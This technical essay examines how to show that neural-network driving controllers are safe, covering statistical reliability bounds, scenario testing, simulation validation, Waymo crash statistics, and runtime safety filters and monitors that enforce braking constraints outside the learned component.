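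Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from Part 7 of IEC 61508 that lists how much failure-free operation each safety integrity level (SIL) requires. The table is guidance for existing software with a history of use. A function in continuous operation requires 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours at SIL 3 and ten times as many at SIL 4. A function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency brake, requires 3,000 demands without a failure at SIL 2 and 30,000 at SIL 3. A test track that presents one obstacle every five minutes can produce 3,000 demands in 250 hours, so testing can meet the requirements for the lower levels if the obstacles on the track resemble those on the road.

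ISO 26262 also gives a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D, but that target applies to random hardware failures, not software. A supplier who promises that rate for a network's braking decisions is misapplying a hardware target. The aviation software standard DO-178C goes further and warns engineers against deriving failure rates from software levels.

### Where the argument comes from

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that software fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. At that rate, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

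They then examined ways around this, such as fixing each bug as it appears, observing how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolating. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

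Butler and Finelli also calculated the effect of faster testing. They assumed a slow system that receives one input per minute, a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and tests that run 1,000 times faster than real operation. They treated each test as an independent trial and again assumed that the trend continued. Finding the last bug would still take 42 years. Today a developer could rent 10,000 computers and finish in a day and a half, so computing time is no longer the main obstacle for software that runs in simulation. But the calculation also assumes that the simulated inputs are like the real ones, which adding computers does not ensure.

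Another approach is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. Butler and Finelli object that confirming this independence would take as much testing as before. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. There is even less reason to assume that two networks trained on the same recordings fail independently, since those recordings may contain no polished tankers.

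Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied similar reasoning to driverless vehicles. They used American crash rates for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The distances depend heavily on what the developers want to show:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
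|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles, and that distance still leaves a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. Demonstrating an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles. Small differences take more miles to establish, so the report's pessimistic conclusion applies most to vehicles that are about as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also point out that the death rate for human drivers changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

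### What the bound takes for granted

Daniels and Tudor give an example of how badly the formula can mislead. A program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By 28 February 2020 it has run for about 35,000 hours without a failure. The formula puts the chance of a failure on the next day at no more than 0.2%, but the program fails that day because the date is 29 February.

The formula assumes that each hour is a new, independent trial, but a thousand vehicles in one city share the same weather and roads, and a vehicle's two-hundredth pass by the same parked van adds little evidence. Version B's failures will probably cluster in a few kinds of scene, such as dark obstacles at dusk, and long stretches of ordinary traffic contain no such scenes. More training data does not necessarily help. The introduction to TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, warns that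 each additional common case can steer a model away from rare but real behaviour.

The test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. Suppose version B completes 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, 1% of them in fog. Those 3 × 10⁶ foggy hours limit its failure rate in fog to 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the manufacturer then sells it in a city with fog 10% of the time, fog alone could contribute 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, ten times the limit the test seemed to set. If the new city has snow and the test had none, the test sets no limit on the failure rate in snow.

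A further assumption is that the system stays the same. Daniels and Tudor note that any change to the software restarts the count of hours unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier ones. Keeping them is hard to justify after retraining, which can change a network's behaviour on any input. Ten thousand hours with ten failures are also weaker evidence than ten thousand hours with none, even if every fault has been repaired, because the next ten thousand hours will probably reveal others.

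Finally, engineers have to notice the failures. If version B starts braking 2 m too late behind a van and the van drives off, no crash occurs, so a crash count misses the failure. They could find the late command in a lidar recording, but only if they check commands against the constraint instead of waiting for collisions.

A failure rate is meaningful for version B. Its answer to a given set of frames is fixed, but the frames it receives in traffic are more or less random. Daniels and Tudor's conclusion that many software reliability models deserve no confidence is therefore slightly too strong for this version, though their objections are good reasons to distrust a rate measured in one place and applied to another.

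### Harder tests instead of more hours

Most hours on the road contain nothing that could cause a failure, so in scenario-based testing, engineers test only situations that could, such as a stationary vehicle behind a bend or a pedestrian between parked cars.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for. They estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles (3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile), which is about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found previously unknown unsafe scenarios.

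It is easy to show that a system this bad is unsafe, because at that rate it would crash a hundred times in only 33,000 miles. To show that a good system crashes no more often than people do, a tester would need about a million miles of ordinary driving without a crash. Choosing the tests well therefore helps more as the system gets better.

Importance sampling is a way to choose difficult tests and still obtain a rate. The tester makes rare scenes common and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

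estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed tests x

Here n is the number of tests, p(x) is how often scene x occurs on the road, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves a dark obstacle in fog, and version B misses half of these obstacles and no others, so its true failure rate is 5 per million encounters. The tester puts dark obstacles in fog into half of 1,000 tests and sees about 250 failures. Each failure has a weight p(x)/q(x) of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.00002/1,000, or 5 per million, which matches the true rate. Reaching the same precision with random encounters would take about 67 million tests.

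This reduction by a factor of 67,000 depends on the tester knowing both p and where the failures are. If dark obstacles in fog are five times as common as the tester thinks, the true failure rate is five times the estimate, and the tester could not tell from the test results. Now suppose version B also misses every polished tanker, and one encounter in 100,000 involves one. The true rate is then 15 per million, but the 500 ordinary tests will almost certainly not include a tanker, so the estimate stays at 5 per million.

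Adaptive stress testing searches for the failures first. A second learning program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as fog density or the moment a pedestrian steps out. It receives a reward when the vehicle crashes and a penalty for implausible disturbances, so it looks for the most likely ways to cause a crash. For version B, it might find that a light mist at 19 m/s is enough to cause a crash. The search can provide scenes for importance sampling, but it does not give a failure rate alone, and a search that finds no crashes may only mean that the search program was poor.

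### Simulation and its validation

All these methods need large numbers of dangerous scenes, which engineers can create cheaply and safely only in simulation. The results then depend on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose version B detects an obstacle at 30 m in simulated fog but only at 25 m in real fog of the same density. At 18 m/s the vehicle needs 27 m to stop, so it avoids the obstacle in every simulated run but hits it at 4.9 m/s on the road.

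To validate a simulator, engineers repeat the same scenes on a track and compare the braking points. This would reveal the error in the fog, but it works only for scenes they can stage. Ullrich and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the real world in steps, improving the simulator and the driving system at each step. Agreement on average is also not enough, because a simulator could match the track in 99 scenes out of 100 and be wrong in the one that makes the network fail.

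The choice of simulated scenes can also make a system look safer than it is. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi operator, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with its own software. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a page of safety data with updates to June 2026, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat common human mistakes. But people had caused all the crashes, so the sample didn't include mistakes that only software makes.

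### Adding to earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculations use no information about the vehicle except the miles it has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would build a vehicle without precautions that already give some confidence in its safety. Its author and colleagues at City, University of London asked instead how much driving can add to that confidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

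For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure before the test that version B fails at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and think there is a 10% chance that a mistake has raised the rate to 10⁻⁶. They then drive three million hours without a failure, which takes 1,000 vehicles about four months. A controller with the higher rate would pass this test only 5% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the higher rate falls from 10% to 0.6%. The test takes a hundredth of the hours that the original bound requires.

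But the result depends on the failure rate the engineers expect a mistake to cause. If that rate is 10⁻⁷, a faulty controller would pass the test 74% of the time, so passing after four months of driving lowers the probability of a mistake only from 10% to about 8%.

Engineers also have to justify the initial 90%. For version A they can point to a proof, but for version B they would have to rely on the same kind of test results that they want to add to it. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that even for ordinary software, the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

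### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The rates are per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
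| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row implies three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The usual 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human rate is exact, the true reduction is between 85% and 99%. The same calculation for crashes with any injury, roughly 183 against 1,024, gives a reduction of 79% to 85%, so chance cannot explain either difference.

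The company publishes these figures itself, but its method comes from peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. Other researchers can check the counts against reports that operators must file with the American government. There is also outside evidence. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to newer human-driven vehicles.

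Several features of the comparison favour Waymo. The company raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of these crashes that are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The human group also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over sober, attentive drivers would be smaller. The data exclude motorways, and none of the cities has much snow.

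Another criticism is that robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. Jang examined 828 crashes of driverless and supervised vehicles from several operators between 2021 and 2024. Among the more severe crashes of vehicles without a driver on board, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied vehicles, the share rose to 44%, so empty seats explain about 42% of the gap. This single-author preprint measures how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the vehicle, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a strong reply to the claim that empty vehicles explain most of the reduction.

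The fleet has now driven close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's table. That figure assumes no fatal crashes, and a single one would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not list deaths separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

### A low average and a broken rule

A crash rate is an average over everything a fleet encounters, so it can be low even if the vehicles violate a safety constraint that has to hold every time. Suppose a vehicle with version B never brakes for a polished tanker on an empty road, and meets one every 50 million miles. This adds 0.02 crashes per million miles. If the vehicle otherwise had Waymo's rate of serious crashes, its total would be 0.03, a seventh of the human rate. Its developers could truthfully advertise 86% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, even though the vehicle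 would fail to brake for every such tanker.

Rear-end crashes are the closest real counterpart to the braking example. Jang found that in the more severe ones, driverless vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Driverless vehicles thus seem to brake in time far more reliably than people do, but not always. The ratio also doesn't show in how many of the remaining crashes the driverless vehicle broke the constraint, because another driver may have cut in so closely that no braking command could have prevented the crash.

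A single crash can also leave it unclear whether the controller was at fault. According to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), a Waymo vehicle travelling at about 17 mph struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the vehicle had slowed to about 6 mph before impact, and the child reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. With the brakes of the example, a vehicle needs 4.8 m to stop from 17 mph and 0.6 m to stop from 6 mph. If the child stepped out less than 4.8 m ahead, the slack was negative from the start and the controller may have done everything right. If the child was visible earlier, the controller may have braked too late. Investigators need the recordings, not a crash rate, to determine which happened.

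A crash rate does not count traffic violations that cause no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In December 2025, Waymo filed a software recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration because its vehicles could drive past such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 cases since the start of the school year, several of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent the problem. Yet Waymo reports that its vehicles in Austin have 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and have had no crash with a serious injury.

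There is a good argument that a vehicle's average safety record should count for more than whether it always obeys a rule. Someone who avoids a serious injury benefits just as much if the vehicle sometimes passes a stopped school bus. Human drivers do this too, and no one has shown that any of them conforms to a braking constraint. Waymo's own figures suggest that keeping its vehicles off the road until it could prove conformance would have led to about 55 more crashes with serious injuries. The company also cites a RAND study which found that deploying vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers can prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

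This argument is a convincing reason to let a fleet with such a record keep driving, but a weaker reason to ignore known violations. When a human driver passes a school bus, only that driver has made the mistake, whereas every vehicle with the same software will tend to make it in the same situation, and the developers can correct them all at once. Children at bus stops may also face a higher risk than the average, which includes everyone else's safer journeys.

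An average can also be calculated only after the miles have been driven, and Waymo pools the results of all its software releases. The Verge Today reports that the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a release used for two months would cover about 35 million miles. If it causes no serious injury in that time, the bound of 3/T limits its rate of serious crashes to 0.09 per million miles, less than half the human rate. If it causes no deaths, the bound limits its death rate only to 8.6 per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report. To claim a lower limit for the newest release, the developers have to argue that it is at least as safe as the earlier ones.

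## Enforcing the constraint outside the learned part

Developers can place a small component between the network and the brakes so that the network cannot cause the hazard by itself. They verify this component in the conventional way and leave the network unverified. They can then retrain the network without making a new safety argument for each release, as long as the component stays the same.

For the braking vehicle, this component takes the gap d and the speed v as inputs and needs only a few lines of code. Engineers can use it to limit what the network's last layer can output, to correct the network's command afterwards, or to hand control to a simpler controller.

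### Output layers that can only emit permitted values

Suppose ordinary code has calculated that the vehicle must now brake at 3.5 m/s² or more, and the brakes can deliver at most 6 m/s². A normal network could still output a command of 1. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, describe a last layer that rules this out. With two limits, it computes

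command = p₁ × 3.5 + p₂ × 6

The earlier layers supply two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the softmax function turns them into the shares p₁ and p₂:

p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂), p₂ = e^z₂ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

Both shares are positive and add up to 1, so the command always lies between 3.5 and 6. For z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12 and the command is 3.8. This bound holds for any weights in the earlier layers, even the random ones before training, so retraining cannot break it. With more corner points, the same formula can keep the combination of steering angle and braking command inside a permitted region.

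The limits change from moment to moment, so the network receives them as an extra input. During training, developers pair each example with many permitted ranges that contain the correct answer, and the network learns to give that answer whichever of these ranges applies.

The limits come from outside the layer. Brosowsky and colleagues allow a human expert, a rule-based program or even a second neural network to set them. If a second network misjudges the gap and sets the lower limit to 0 instead of 3.5, a command close to 0 is possible again.

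### Filters that correct a command

A safety filter sits behind the network and changes a command only if it is dangerous. For the braking vehicle, it can use the slack h = d − v²/(2a). Let u be the deceleration. The gap shrinks at a rate of v and the stopping distance at a rate of (v/a) × u, so

dh/dt = −v + vu/a

The filter could wait until h reaches zero and then brake fully. A smoother rule limits how fast the slack may shrink:

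dh/dt + h ≥ 0

Here h has a weight of 1 per second. If there are 6 m of slack, it may shrink by at most 6 m per second, and if there is none left, it may not shrink at all. Inserting dh/dt and solving for u gives

u ≥ a(1 − h/v)

At 15 m/s and a gap of 25 m, the slack is 6.25 m and the vehicle must brake at 3.5 m/s² or more. The filter raises a network command of 1 to 3.5, and leaves a command of 4 alone. If the network never asks for more than 1, the filter's minimum gradually rises to about 5.1 m/s². After t seconds, the slack is still at least 6.25 × e^(−t) metres, which never reaches zero. (This again supposes brakes that respond at once. To allow for a delay of 0.2 s, engineers can subtract 3 m from the gap, which raises the minimum from 3.5 to 4.7 m/s².)

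The designer chooses the weight. At 1 per second, the filter begins to brake a vehicle at 15 m/s when the obstacle is 33.75 m away, although full braking from 18.75 m would be enough. At 5 per second, it begins at 21.75 m and brakes more abruptly. TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition, clause 10.2.3) warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it mimics the limiter, leaving no reason to use a network. The clause suggests barrier functions, such as h in this example, for systems whose state responds to commands with a delay.

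A real vehicle has to obey several limits at once. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, attached a filter with five rules to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end driving network. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and fast turns. Each one produces a limit on acceleration and braking or on steering, and the filter picks the permitted command closest to the original:

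minimise ½‖x − x₀‖² over all permitted x

where x₀ is the network's command. They tested this in the CARLA simulator, on routes with rare hazards:

| Share of routes with | Network alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

On routes where the hazards looked unfamiliar, the vehicle completed 81.3% cleanly with the filter, up from 70.7% without it. The figures without the filter come from a public leaderboard rather than a new run, so differences in set-up may account for some of the change. With three runs of 100 routes, the vehicle collisions would amount to 14 against 10, a difference that could be due to chance, but the drop in collisions with fixed objects is too large for chance to explain.

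### Monitors that switch to a fallback controller

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor leaves the network in full control until the situation becomes dangerous, then gives control to a simpler controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists four parts: a primary controller, a safety controller, a monitor that watches for violations, and decision logic that selects which controller's command to use. The primary controller can be a network, complex conventional software or a human pilot.

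The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the fallback. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains that designers begin with a safe region, which excludes all collisions. They then identify a smaller recovery region within it, containing the states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. The monitor switches at the edge of the recovery region.

The fallback for the braking vehicle is full braking. With the control delays described earlier, the monitor must switch to it when h ≤ 0.2v, which at 15 m/s means a gap of 21.75 m. At the same speed and a gap of 25 m, the monitor would not intervene, while the filter with a weight of 1 would already be braking at 3.5 m/s².

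There may be no formula for the recovery region when vehicles turn and other traffic moves. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that calculates which states the vehicle could reach while it is driving. The monitor switches controllers if that set touches an obstacle or the set of states another vehicle could reach.

The fallback can be a second controller rather than a stop. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Boeing 777 has a complex controller for normal flight and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

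A monitor can also request a new command from the network. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the safety layer sends the violated limit back with the request. For the braking vehicle, that limit might be "at least 3.5 m/s²". The fallback takes over only if the new command also fails the check. The proof that every executed command is safe assumes nothing about the network, but requires a check that never approves an unsafe command, a fallback that keeps the vehicle recoverable, and a recoverable starting state.

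### Where the limits come from

A stationary obstacle is the easiest case. For moving traffic, many filters use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues use this version of its safe distance behind a vehicle travelling in the same direction:

safe distance = v²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f) + v × delay

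Here v_f is the speed of the vehicle in front and a_f its deceleration. (The original formula also allows for the rear vehicle speeding up during the delay.) If the rear vehicle travels at 15 m/s with a delay of 0.2 s and the vehicle in front is stationary, the safe distance is 21.75 m, the same as in the earlier braking rule. If the vehicle in front also travels at 15 m/s and can brake at no more than 6 m/s², 3 m is enough. If it can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance rises to 7.7 m.

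The result depends heavily on what engineers assume about other vehicles and their drivers. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the kinds of assumption such a model must include, such as how hard other vehicles may brake and how quickly their drivers react. It does not set the numerical values, so an assessor still has to ask where they came from. A vehicle that follows every RSS formula can also still crash if another driver cuts in 3 m ahead and brakes hard, although the vehicle would not be considered responsible under RSS.

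Industrial robots have used such rules, called speed and separation monitoring, for years. Suppose a worker walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the worker at 1 m/s. The system needs 0.1 s to react and the arm another 0.3 s to stop. In that time the worker covers 0.64 m and the arm 0.25 m, so the system has to trigger the stop at 0.89 m, plus a margin for the sensor. A learned planner may move the arm freely at larger distances.

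This works well in a factory because a laser scanner can measure the distance to anything that reflects light without recognising it, and a stopped robot arm is usually safe. On roads, measuring distance without recognising the object is less often enough, and stopping is less reliably safe.

### Redundancy and ASIL decomposition

Both functional safety and AI standards favor enforcing the constraint outside the learned part. TR 5469 (clause 10.2) accepts any one of three architectures as sufficient: a conventional backup with a way to switch to it, a supervision function that keeps commands within limits, or several learned components that vote. Adding a separately programmed emergency brake can also move the learned driver from usage level A1 to level C.

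ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which developers divide a requirement between redundant parts and can develop one or both to a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can be split into D and QM, C and A, or B and B. D and QM is the useful pair for an unverified network, because the network then needs only ordinary quality management, while the monitor and its fallback must meet ASIL D. With B and B, the monitor would only have to meet ASIL B, but so would the network, and most of the difficulty of verifying it would remain.

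Each part must be able to satisfy the requirement alone, and the parts must be independent. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that verifies the independence and diversity of redundant subsystems while the vehicle is running.

A monitor protects much less well if its failures are not independent of the network's. Suppose the network brakes too late on one demand in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both occur together once in 10 million demands. If instead both rely on the same camera, and half of the network's failures come from low sun that also blinds the monitor, they fail together about once in 20,000 demands, or 500 times as often.

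TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors to make redundant networks more diverse. Developers still have to support a claim of independence with verification and simulation.

### The monitor also has to find the obstacle

The filter's formula depends on correct values of d and v. If the measured gap is always 5 m too large, the filter at a true gap of 25 m calculates a slack of 11.25 m and requires braking at only 1.5 m/s². It brakes harder later, but if the network never brakes, the vehicle still hits the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s. If perception misses the obstacle, the filter does not intervene.

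For version A, engineers can verify the equipment that measures the quantities the filter needs. A filter behind version B would need a second network to estimate the gap from the camera images, and engineers would have to verify that network instead. Jackson and colleagues point out that in Simplex designs generally, the software that interprets sensor data remains part of the trusted base, the part of a system on which its safety depends.

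The filter in CARLA takes object detections, a map of the scene and the planned path from the same network whose commands it checks. If the planned path appears to lead around an obstacle, the filter checks a narrower corridor and leaves it to the network to avoid the obstacle. Radar helped when the network did not recognise an object, including a painted wall that it took for open road. But about half of the pedestrian collisions remained, although one of the five rules is specifically meant to prevent them.

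Engineers can avoid this dependence with a sensor that measures distance directly. Bansal and colleagues build on Perception Simplex, an earlier design whose safety layer finds obstacles with lidar and a conventional algorithm that groups nearby points. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Suppose k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 m. The algorithm then detects anything at least 0.7 m tall from 30 m away, which allows a speed of 17.8 m/s (64 km/h) with the brakes and delays of the example. An obstacle only 0.3 m tall is certain to appear only within 10 m, and the vehicle could drive no faster than 9.8 m/s (35 km/h).

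With such a sensor, engineers could make version B conform for all obstacles above a stated height, even if the network never braked. The guarantee would not cover low objects or conditions in which the lidar fails. The safety layer can detect an obstacle but cannot identify it, and its only possible response is to stop.

A vehicle may not need to stop for an obstacle in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the safety layer use lane markings detected by a network, which safety standards normally forbid. They derive the conditions for doing so from a graph of the dependencies between functions. Lane detection counts as independent of obstacle detection if neither uses the other's output, although both may use the same camera. Low sun could then make the networks both misplace a lane line and miss a vehicle. Even if the lidar detected that vehicle, the safety layer could ignore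 it as being in another lane.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can check whether the network is likely to be wrong, rather than find the obstacle itself. An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The developers of version B could use one to slow the vehicle down in weather that the training images did not include.

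Simple range checks are rarely enough. Suppose the training data for version A include speeds up to 30 m/s and gaps down to 5 m, but no high speed combined with a small gap. An input of 28 m/s and 10 m passes both range checks even though the training data contain nothing like it. TR 5469 notes that such missing combinations are harder to find when there are many inputs, and an image has hundreds of thousands of inputs.

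More elaborate detectors also make statistical errors. Suppose one in 1,000 scenes is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar scenes and 1% of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 92% of its alarms are false. It also misses 10 unfamiliar scenes.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would not reliably identify the network's errors, because a network can handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail on an ordinary one. The network's confidence is not a reliable substitute, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, according to TR 5469. TR 5469 suggests monitoring outputs as well as inputs, since this can also catch errors on familiar scenes.

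### A measured detection rate

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) measured how well an output monitor works. Their framework, FAME, turns a formally written requirement into a small monitoring program. They applied FAME to YOLOv4, a network that detects objects in camera images, in the CARLA simulator. The requirement was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead must have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames.

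In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed in 31, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures (93.5%). With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in another 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% per scenario. At that rate, a vehicle that met 100 such situations a day could stop needlessly three or four times, so the result does not establish that the monitor is ready for traffic.

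The detection rate is also less independent than it appears, because the evaluation counted the network's failures as violations of the same requirement that the monitor enforces. The two misses are more informative. In both, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the requirement, which covered only objects classified as pedestrians, did not apply.

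The proposed remedy is a rule that the network must never label a pedestrian as a "statue". A simulator records which objects are pedestrians, but a monitor on the road would need a second source for this information. The monitor did catch a pedestrian who disappeared from the network's output in glare, because the network had detected the person earlier, but it could not have flagged someone the network never detected.

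Yang and Wang also propose pairing an AI component that performs an ASIL D function with a monitor developed to ASIL B. Under the decomposition rules, the AI component would also have to meet ASIL B. The experiment did not test whether an alarm leaves enough time to stop. In one scenario, the glare lasted about 1.5 s. A vehicle at 15 m/s travels 22.5 m in that time, which is further than its stopping distance.

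A monitor can become less effective even if nobody changes it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli used simulations to study how further training a network affects its safety monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of a network's 100 failures, and retraining removes 80 of those 90 but none of the other 10. The monitor now catches only 10 of the remaining 20 failures. Engineers who assumed a detection rate of 90% would expect 2 undetected failures instead of 10. Retraining the network therefore affects a safety argument that relies on a statistical monitor. The filter with a trusted d and v avoids this problem because it does not depend on the network being right.

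### Needless stops and missing safe states

A monitor that misses few hazards tends to intervene too often. If a monitor checks the road ten times a second and wrongly triggers an emergency stop once in a million checks, the vehicle will brake hard for no reason about every 28 hours of driving. On a motorway, another vehicle could hit it from behind.

Such interventions also make a vehicle less useful. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues found that their filter lowered the share of clean runs from 93.3% to 92.3% on familiar routes, where the driving network already did well, and from 99.0% to 94.8% on Bench2Drive, another set of simulated routes. They attribute the losses to the filter's conservative margins. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) observes that in systems with a separate safety channel, the lowest-performing channel often determines how the whole system behaves.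 For example, a vehicle with an excellent driving network will still stop in snowfall if its monitor mistakes snowflakes for obstacles.

Stopping is also not always safe. In one simulated case, the network planned a route into the oncoming lane, and the filter stopped the car there because no permitted command remained. The benchmark recorded a timeout instead of a collision. On a real road, a car stopped in the oncoming lane is a serious hazard, as is one stopped in a tunnel or on a level crossing. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the Boeing 777 needs a second controller that can fly the plane.

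Engineers can reduce the problem with intermediate responses, such as slowing down or pulling over. But a fallback that steers to the roadside has to detect the edge of the road and any cyclist there, so it needs much of the perception that the design was meant to keep out of the safety component. Handing control to a person is not a simple solution either. Jackson and colleagues warn that people who only supervise become less attentive.

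### Learned drivers with a separate checker

Carmakers already sell vehicles with this kind of architecture. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the Mercedes-Benz CLA as combining an end-to-end learned driver with a classical safety stack running in parallel. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA's full system also includes a "policy and safety evaluator".

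The CLA received the highest overall score that Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, gave in 2025. The score covers the whole vehicle, including how well it protects people in a crash, so it is weak evidence about the classical stack. Kani does not report how often that stack intervenes or how often it does so needlessly.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is apparently not purely rule-based, since Waymo calls it "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the foundation model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the trajectory and the check both depend on that model's representation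 of the road, the check could fail to reject a trajectory that hits an obstacle missing from that representation.

Waymo's low crash rates show that the combination works well on average, but not how much the validation layer contributes. An assessor could not treat that layer as a conventionally verified monitor for ASIL decomposition.

### Whether a simple checker is enough for the open road

According to Jackson and colleagues, a monitor for road vehicles must be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of normal conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor can have any two of these properties but not all three.

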